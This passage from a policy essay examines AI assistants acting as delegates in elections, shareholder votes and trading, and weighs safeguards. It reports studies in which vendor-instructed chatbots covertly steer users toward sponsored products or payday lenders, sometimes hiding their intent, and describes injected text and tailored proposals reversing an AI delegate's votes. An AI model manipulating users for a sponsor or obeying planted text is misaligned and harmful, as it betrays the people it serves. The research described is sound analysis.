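A vendor or campaign could also instruct a model to take sides. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations raised support for the candidate the model argued for by 2–3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points, presumably because fewer people had firm views. People are also more likely to need an assistant's help with such measures than with a presidential race.

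Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the experiment does not show how well an undisclosed attempt would work.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems arguing for British policy positions changed opinions more than professional canvassers and champion debaters did. Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's advantage seemed to come from volume, since it disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones.

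This rapid decay is less reassuring for AI delegates than for campaign advertising, because a voter may consult her assistant while she fills in the ballot. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that even if both sides of a campaign can use the best model, its supplier can still decide which positions it will argue for.

An assistant might also influence a result without changing anyone's mind. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The AI versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the cause. An assistant that reminded only one side's supporters to vote could have a similar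 effect. But the researchers paid people to take part, and signing a petition takes much less effort than voting.

### Paid recommendations

Steering can be much stronger when people have no firm preference. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Of those using a search engine that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first without promoting them, which was not a significant difference. It was 61.2% when the chatbot had instructions to persuade.

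Only 22% of people in that last group said they had noticed any bias. A warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the share who chose a sponsored book to 55.5%, though the drop could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent lowered the share further, to 40.7%, but even fewer people noticed the bias.

An e-book is a small purchase, and people would probably resist more if a chatbot tried to change their vote for president. But when the bookkeeper chooses between two similar index funds, or votes on a company director she has never heard of, she may be about as open to suggestion as the readers were.

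### Schwab's cash

A vendor can also profit from a default setting without persuading anyone. In March 2015, the American broker Charles Schwab launched a robo-adviser that charged no advisory fee but kept part of every client's money in cash. Schwab's bank lent out the cash and kept the difference between the interest it earned and what it paid clients. The law firm Seward & Kissel reports that Schwab made almost $46 million this way, and that it had set cash levels in advance to reach revenue targets. According to LexBlog, management chose an average cash holding of 12.5% in place of a fee.

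Schwab's own analyses showed that the cash would leave clients with less money under most market conditions, for the same risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). The announcement does not give clients' total losses. A $10,000 account with the average share in cash would hold $1,250 of it. If that money could have earned four percentage points more elsewhere, the client lost $50 a year. A typical robo-adviser's fee of 0.25%, according to the financial adviser Michael Kitces, quoted in ThinkAdvisor (2022), would have cost $25. The cash would have helped in a year when shares and bonds fell.

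Clients could see how much cash they held but not why. Schwab made some disclosures about the cash, according to Regulatory Compliance Watch's *Schwab settles SEC enforcement action for $186M*, but until November 2018 its official documents attributed the amount to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology", and its advertisements promised no hidden fees. In June 2022, Schwab agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. It said it had addressed the matter years earlier, according to the Retirement Income Journal.

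### What a broker gains from more trading

A broker that earns money on every trade has a similar conflict of interest when it offers an agent. Suppose the broker earns one cent per $100 traded, and the gap between buying and selling prices costs the customer five cents per $100. An agent managing $1,700 that replaces the whole portfolio every quarter trades $13,600 a year, which earns the broker $1.36 and costs the customer $6.80. If it replaces the portfolio every trading day, the broker earns about $85 a year and the customer loses about $425, a quarter of her money.

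Robinhood has described its mission as becoming "the #1 place for active traders", but it has not disclosed whether customers trade more after they start using an agent. By default, customers must approve each order, which could restrain their trading. OpenAI and Anthropic have less to gain from an extra trade than Robinhood does, although a busier agent uses their models more. An agent might reduce trading by following a long-term rule that its owner would have abandoned.

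Robinhood could settle the question by comparing how much each customer traded before and after getting an agent. It would need to allow for the possibility that people sign up just when they want to trade more.

### Andy Hall's two delegates

The political scientist Andy Hall tested how instructions and outside text affect an AI voter in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* (2026). To build a personal delegate, he and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a summary of his views on corporate governance. He then gave the delegate a politically charged shareholder proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting against the proposal, as Hall would have, and gave reasons he recognised as his own.

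The second system imitated a proxy adviser. Hall gave Claude Sonnet 4 instructions based on ISS's principles and asked it about 35 real shareholder proposals. It matched ISS on more than 90% of them. But the match depended on how the instructions were worded. Emphasising "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability", for example, changed it noticeably, though Hall does not say by how much. An investor that replaces ISS with an AI model therefore still has to choose which values guide its votes, and that choice may depend on a phrase in instructions that its clients never see.

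A match on 32 of 35 proposals is consistent with a true match rate from about 78% to 97%. Hall also seems to have adjusted the instructions until they worked on these proposals, so the system might do worse on new ones. He doesn't say how many of the 35 proposals ISS opposed. If ISS opposed nearly all of them, a system that always voted no would have scored almost as well.

Text added to a proposal could reverse either system's vote. The system with ISS's principles was much harder to influence than the same model without them, which suggests that detailed instructions offer some protection. Hall acknowledges that the text that reversed this system's vote would look out of place in a real shareholder proposal.

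Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which develops AI models, and from a16z crypto, which invests in blockchain companies. Both could benefit if AI delegates became popular. However, his conclusion does little to promote AI delegates, since he says he won't let his own vote unsupervised again anytime soon.

### Proposals written for AI readers

Hall expects people who draft proposals to start writing for AI models. He imagines a 2028 California campaign testing the wording of a housing measure on the major models before filing it, much as website owners write for search engines. There is some evidence that this can work for products. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites an experiment in which altered web content made Bing's AI 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular camera.

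A small effect on a popular assistant could decide a vote. If a fifth of voters follow the same assistant, and better drafting by a campaign changes the assistant's advice to one in ten of them from No to Yes, the margin moves by 2 × 0.2 × 0.1, or four percentage points. The campaign could privately test thousands of drafts on the same model, which it could never do with the voters themselves.

Companies already design pay packages to satisfy the proxy adviser ISS, but doing so means changing the package or at least its terms. A ballot campaign can look for wording that is more persuasive to AI assistants without changing what the measure does. But opponents can write for the models too, and vendors update their models often, so wording that works in spring may fail by November.

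In markets, someone trying to steer assistants would tailor news and commentary. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, found that false news could mislead different models into the same trade. Shared commentary had the same effect in the simulations by Ross and colleagues.

### Biased advisers and biased vendors

Human advisers can be biased too. One who earns commission may recommend an expensive fund, and ISS sells consulting to companies whose proposals it judges. But a financial adviser has perhaps a few hundred clients, whereas Charles Schwab said in its *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC* that its robo-adviser had benefited hundreds of thousands of people. A popular chatbot can reach many millions. Separate advisers are also less likely to all be biased in the same direction.

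Outsiders should find it easier to detect bias in an AI vendor than in a human adviser. The Dutch data protection authority was able to put the same questions to four chatbots repeatedly, which would be difficult with human advisers who meet clients in private. Personalisation makes such tests harder, because ChatGPT's answers lean slightly towards each user's own party.

Switching chatbots takes minutes, although the new one won't have the old one's notes, whereas changing a financial adviser can mean paperwork, an awkward conversation and sometimes a tax bill. But chatbot users need a reason to switch, and most readers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment never noticed anything wrong. A different model may not help either, because the five models in that experiment were about equally persuasive under the same instructions, and the Dutch chatbots mostly favoured the same two parties.

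Users can also write their own instructions, and this can work very well. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave models a vendor's instruction that mentioned sponsoring airlines, then asked for help with a flight. On average, ten openly available models recommended a sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, although it cost about twice as much as the alternative. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rate fell to 1.0%. For two OpenAI models, it fell from 53% to zero.

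A table helps most when the important difference is a number such as a price. For Proposition 44, someone still has to choose which consequences to list, and a biased assistant could leave out the closure of small clinics. The user also has to think to ask for a table. Maier and colleagues see no comparable remedy for people in financial distress. When a vendor instructed the ten open models to promote payday lenders, they did so in 958 of 1,000 conversations with such users.

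## Rules and safeguards, and the evidence for each

People in financial distress are unlikely to think of asking for a neutral table, so they depend on the law and on whoever designs the assistant. Under American law, the clinic bookkeeper's assistant can't cast her ballot, but it may soon be able to vote her shares under a standing instruction, and it can already trade for her with few conditions.

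### Public elections

No jurisdiction appears to let software cast a ballot in a public election, though some let one person vote on behalf of another. Germany bans proxy voting. A Dutch voter can act as proxy for at most two others, and a British voter for at most four. Limits this low would rule out any assistant with more than a few users.

Ballot secrecy is a separate obstacle. Buying votes is risky when the buyer can't check how anyone voted, but an assistant that marked the ballot would leave a record the buyer could inspect. California mails every registered voter a ballot, so the bookkeeper can go through all fourteen propositions with her assistant at home, though she still has to sign the return envelope herself.

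Federal law also lets voters who need help because of a disability, or because they can't read, choose anyone except their employer or union to help them. The exception keeps out people with power over the voter. No similar rule seems to stop a vendor with a stake in Proposition 44 from advising her on it.

The European Union's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if the provider intends it to influence an election or how people vote, unless voters never see its output. Providers of high-risk systems must assess risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. A specialised voting aid such as keus.nl would probably count as high-risk. The vendor of a general chatbot can argue that it never intended to give voting advice, although far more people use its product. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them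 until as late as December 2027.

### The executive order on proxy advisers

The American government distrusts the voting advice that proxy advisers such as ISS and Glass Lewis give to many investors. President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 told the SEC to consider making proxy advisers register as investment advisers and disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest.

The order also raised the question of whether investors who use the same proxy adviser might form a "group" under Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act. Investors who act together and own more than 5% of a company must disclose their joint stake. Three fund managers with 2% each would not have to file separately, but they would as a group. Daly, the SEC official who spoke about proxy voting in January 2026, said there was a "real concern" that habitually following one adviser could put a manager in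 such a group. A commentary on the speech, *SEC Investment Management Director Questions ‘Vote-All’ Proxy Practices*, predicts that the industry will challenge any such rule. The rule might rarely apply, because funds that robo-voted with ISS cast only 1.1% of votes in 2021. At a typical company, they would probably fall well short of 5% even if the SEC counted them all as one group.

Daly ended the speech with what he called a plug for AI, imagining an agent that could read hundreds of proxy statements, compare them with a manager's stated values and recommend votes, "pretty much, for free". He added that someone would have to review its output. But he had also said that overriding a default setting takes a lot of effort, and this applies to an AI's recommendations as much as to ISS's. If a hundred managers replaced ISS with the same model, his complaint about near-identical voting records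 could soon apply to them too.

### Standing instructions to vote with the board

The SEC discourages managers from following one adviser, but its staff has let companies sign up small shareholders to vote as the board recommends. Federal rules normally limit a proxy to a single upcoming meeting. In September 2025, ExxonMobil asked the staff to let it collect standing instructions instead, as Ho, Grannis and Pinder explain in *Applying A Retail Voting Program in Practice*. The staff replied with a no-action letter, which means it will not recommend enforcement if ExxonMobil runs the program as described.

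*Retail Voting Programs* (Zaba and Liekefett, 2025) describes programs that only individual investors can join. Their shares are voted as the board recommends, though investors may exclude contested director elections and mergers. State law must also permit a standing instruction. According to the law firm Dorsey (2025), Delaware law does, because a proxy there can last indefinitely if its terms provide for that.

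Goldman Sachs received its own letter on 28 September 2026, and Tesla received one the next day. According to *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026), any company may copy Tesla's version. Shareholders can join at any time of year. *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board* (Lambert, 2026) reports that their votes go in as soon as Tesla files its proxy statement with the SEC, before they have received it. They can change any vote or leave for free, and they get a reminder at least once a year. Those who choose the broader of two options would automatically support the board on a merger, and Elon Musk has repeatedly hinted at one with SpaceX. Tesla also describes "hubs" at brokers, where a customer could join many companies' programmes at once.

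Goldman plans to invite its employees to join, which creates a risk of pressure from their employer. The SEC staff's letter, *The Goldman Sachs Group, Inc* (2026), records Goldman's promise that joining would not affect pay or promotion.

Companies want these programmes because few individuals vote. Hunter puts turnout at about 30% for individuals and 77% for institutions. The institutional figure is well below the 91% reported for 2017, perhaps because the two sources count differently. Tesla has spent more than $2 million soliciting individuals' votes for its last two annual meetings, according to 中财网's *SEC批准特斯拉自动投票计划 活动人士担忧* (2026).

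Goldman's 2025 vote on $80 million of bonuses illustrates how much a programme could change. Out of every 100 shares, roughly 50 were voted for the bonuses, 25 were voted against and 25 were not voted. Individuals own about 30 of every 100 shares. At their usual voting rate, 21 of those would not be voted, and if half of the 21 joined the programme, the board would gain 10.5 votes. Support would rise from 67% to 71%, so the protest would still be obvious. But the same 10.5 votes would turn a board's 41 to 34 defeat into a 44.5 to 41 win.

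James McRitchie, an activist investor, called the design "blatantly one-sided". He wants shareholders to be able to give standing instructions based on their own priorities, such as protecting the climate or limiting executive pay. Supporters reply that joining is voluntary and that people who never voted will now count. Vlad Tenev, chief executive of Robinhood, which worked with Tesla on the plan, called it "a voting program that empowers retail investors". In November, the shareholder group As You Sow challenged Robinhood's own voting arrangements, according to EconoTimes' *As You Sow Presses Robinhood To Expand Proxy Voting Choices* (2026).

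Turnout would rise, as supporters say, but no more people would have read the proposal. Something similar happened when Event Horizon switched to AI agents. The board also has a stake in votes on its own executives' pay. The effect has been small so far because companies made little use of such programmes in the 2026 season.

On 8 October 2026, the SEC's staff said that companies need not offer any instruction except to follow the board, but that a programme may, under certain conditions, let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations. The third party could presumably be a climate group, which would partly meet McRitchie's objection, or the vendor of an AI assistant, which could then easily influence the votes of thousands of small shareholders.

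### Abstaining, mirroring and passing votes through

In early December 2026, the SEC addressed proxy voting by index funds and other investors that follow a fixed formula. Its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* confirms that a manager and client can agree that the manager will not vote at all, or will only vote "abstain". An abstention still counts towards a quorum, the minimum share of votes a meeting needs to be valid. The guidance cites an estimate that about 3% of meetings would miss their quorum if index funds did not take part.

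*SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) describes two other methods that the SEC accepts. Under mirror voting, a fund splits its votes in the same proportions as a company's other shareholders. Under pass-through voting, the fund's investors state their preferences or pick a policy from a menu, and the fund divides its votes to match.

Under mirror voting, a fund splits its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. This keeps the fund's opinion out of the result but gives everyone else more influence, including shareholders who all follow the same adviser. Suppose index funds hold 25 of every 100 shares voted, and the holders of another 15 all follow the same AI model. If the funds decide for themselves, the model controls 15% of the vote. If the funds mirror the other 75 shares, it controls 15 out of 75, or 20%. Abstaining has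 the same effect on the balance between votes for and against.

By July 2026, 507,000 people with $151.3 billion in Vanguard's funds were taking part in its pass-through voting programme, up from 82,000 people with $9 billion a year earlier. Measured by money, 38% chose to follow the board, 28% chose the funds' own policy and 1% chose mirror voting. About two-thirds of the money therefore followed either the board or the funds' own policy, even though investors had been asked what they wanted.

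SEC chairman Paul Atkins urged managers on 3 December to rely less on any single source of voting advice, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). This is sensible but hard to reconcile with programmes that need only offer the option of voting with the board.

Shareholders may also have fewer contested questions to vote on. In September, the SEC proposed to drop its rule on shareholder proposals and leave the subject to the states and to companies' own rules (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). Critics see the plan as a blow to corporate reform (Kerber, *SEC proposes to end shareholder vote oversight, a blow to reformers*, 2026).

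### Who answers for an agent's trades

If the bookkeeper's agent buys the wrong stock, she normally bears the loss. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a valid contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. Robinhood's terms also leave losses with the customer. She might have a claim against a vendor that hid a conflict of interest, as Schwab did. But Schwab was managing its clients' money as their adviser, and Robinhood says that hosting an agent is not advice.

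It is harder to hold anyone responsible for the combined actions of many agents. American law generally requires intent for market manipulation and an agreement for price-fixing. When ten thousand agents sell in response to the same headline, there is neither, and each customer may have given a reasonable instruction.

The Bank of England has begun to study this problem. In April 2026, it told Parliament's Treasury Committee that its tests would focus on herding that could worsen sell-offs, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In June, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that agents reacting alike to the same trigger could amplify volatility in a crisis. She asked whether markets need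 something like a kill switch, which would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty models caused a crash, but she did not propose one.

In June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched an experiment with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, described in the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). LLM agents and simple rule-based programs will manage portfolios in an artificial market so that researchers can see what makes their decisions more or less alike. The BIS also wants to study the agents under stress and test ways to change their behaviour. The partners have not yet published results, so the case for any particular safeguard has to rest on older, less direct evidence.

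### Mixing models, or mixing what they read

There is only modest evidence that having people use different models reduces correlated error. In the betting experiment by Begin and colleagues, mixing four model families in a group of ten forecasters added the equivalent of only about one independent forecaster. Ross and colleagues found that sharing a provider made no significant difference to how similarly two models traded.

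Variety also leaves some people with a worse model. Suppose the best assistant is right 80% of the time. Li and Hai's formula, with the correlation of about 0.59 that they measured between families, implies that if a large mix of models are each right 75% of the time, their majority is right 81% of the time, which is hardly better than if everyone used the best assistant. If the models are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 75% of the time, which is worse than if everyone used the best assistant.

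A regulator that wants variety among AI systems might do better to look at how they work than at who sells them. According to the ECB's summary of the experiment by Anand and colleagues on a simulated fund, financial stability may depend as much on how an AI makes decisions as on the state of the economy, because trial-and-error learners and LLMs reacted so differently to the risk of default.

Giving assistants different material to read looks more promising. In Song's experiment, agents that read different documents traded far less alike, and their profits were not consistently lower. An assistant could also use what its own user knows, for instance by asking the bookkeeper what she has seen in her clinic's accounts before advising her on Proposition 44.

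Separate sources can also be unreliable. A voter whose assistant reads only her own party's newspapers avoids one group's shared mistakes but picks up those of her party's readers.

### Publishing the instructions

If vendors had to publish the instructions they give a delegate, they would find it harder to favour a sponsor. Few users would read the instructions, though, and even a plain warning may have little effect, as happened in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment.

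Researchers and journalists would benefit more from publication of the instructions. Malenko and Shen could isolate ISS's influence because they knew the threshold it used. But publication also helps people tailor their writing to the delegate, as when a company that knows it looks for "long-term shareholder value" puts those words in its proposal. Vendors could avoid this by showing the instructions only to an auditor, in confidence, though neither publication nor a confidential audit would reveal a bias that the model acquired in training.

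### Capping one vendor's share

A cap on each vendor's share has the clearest theoretical support. In the model of copying, a large electorate whose members are each right 60% of the time will almost certainly still choose correctly when a shared source is wrong, as long as fewer than one in six voters follow it. But three vendors with 10% each do as much damage as one with 30% if their models make the same mistake, and the evidence on mixing models suggests they often will.

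A cap would also turn people away from the best assistant, and nobody could enforce it in an election where voters only read advice. A cap is most practical in a DAO, where anyone can count the votes that a known delegate controls. Even there, a vendor could evade it by running one model under several names.

### Slowing down and stopping

Delays work badly when people can gain by acting before everyone else, as Chile's daily limit on pension transfers showed. China had a similar problem in January 2016 with a new rule that closed its stock market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule shut the market twice in its first four trading days, and the regulator suspended it for fear that it was making investors rush to sell.

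A kill switch for AI agents could also backfire. Suppose agents in a falling market are selling $60 million of shares and buying $40 million. Stopping them removes $20 million of net selling and steadies the price. But if they are selling $40 million and buying $60 million, because many of them follow rules like a target-date fund's, stopping them makes the fall worse. A regulator would have to see the agents' orders separately from other orders before using the switch. Robinhood's separate agentic accounts would make that fairly easy, but a customer who copies a chatbot's advice by hand looks like any other customer.

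The closest real test is a ChatGPT outage, but the comparison days in Xiaoxue He's study are too unreliable to support a policy.

Waiting to vote has almost no downside in company votes. Tesla's programme votes as early as possible, whereas Glass Lewis's platform usually waits until four days before the meeting. The extra weeks give journalists and other shareholders time to find mistakes in the proposal, and participants time to change their votes.

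### Asking first, or abstaining

Asking the principal to confirm each action should catch cases where the assistant has misunderstood her. It does less to prevent correlated errors, because everyone asked to confirm sees the same convincing reasons. Few Habermolt users revised what their agents had written, and Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a human for every action an agent takes.

Asking the user less often may work better. An assistant could vote on reappointing an auditor without asking but check with the user about a merger, much as funds with custom policies concentrate their manual votes on contentious meetings. Waiting for an answer can cost a day trader money but seldom matters to someone saving for retirement.

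When the principal doesn't answer, the assistant can guess or abstain. On a question of preference, a wrong vote moves the margin by two votes, while a missing vote moves it by one. In the parks example, if the assistant had abstained for the 6,000 opponents whose views it misread, the measure would have failed, as it should have, by 499,000 to 495,000. This safeguard depends on the assistant being able to detect when it is unsure.

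On a question with a correct answer, the better choice depends on how accurate the other voters are. Suppose the 21 followers in the jury example abstain instead, and a coin toss settles any tie. If the other 80 voters are each right 60% of the time, abstaining raises the group's accuracy from 79% to about 96%. If they are each right only 51% of the time, it lowers the group's accuracy from 70% to about 57%.

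Abstention does the most harm when non-voters differ from voters, as the Aarau simulations suggested. In a DAO, abstention also makes it cheaper to take control of the organization.
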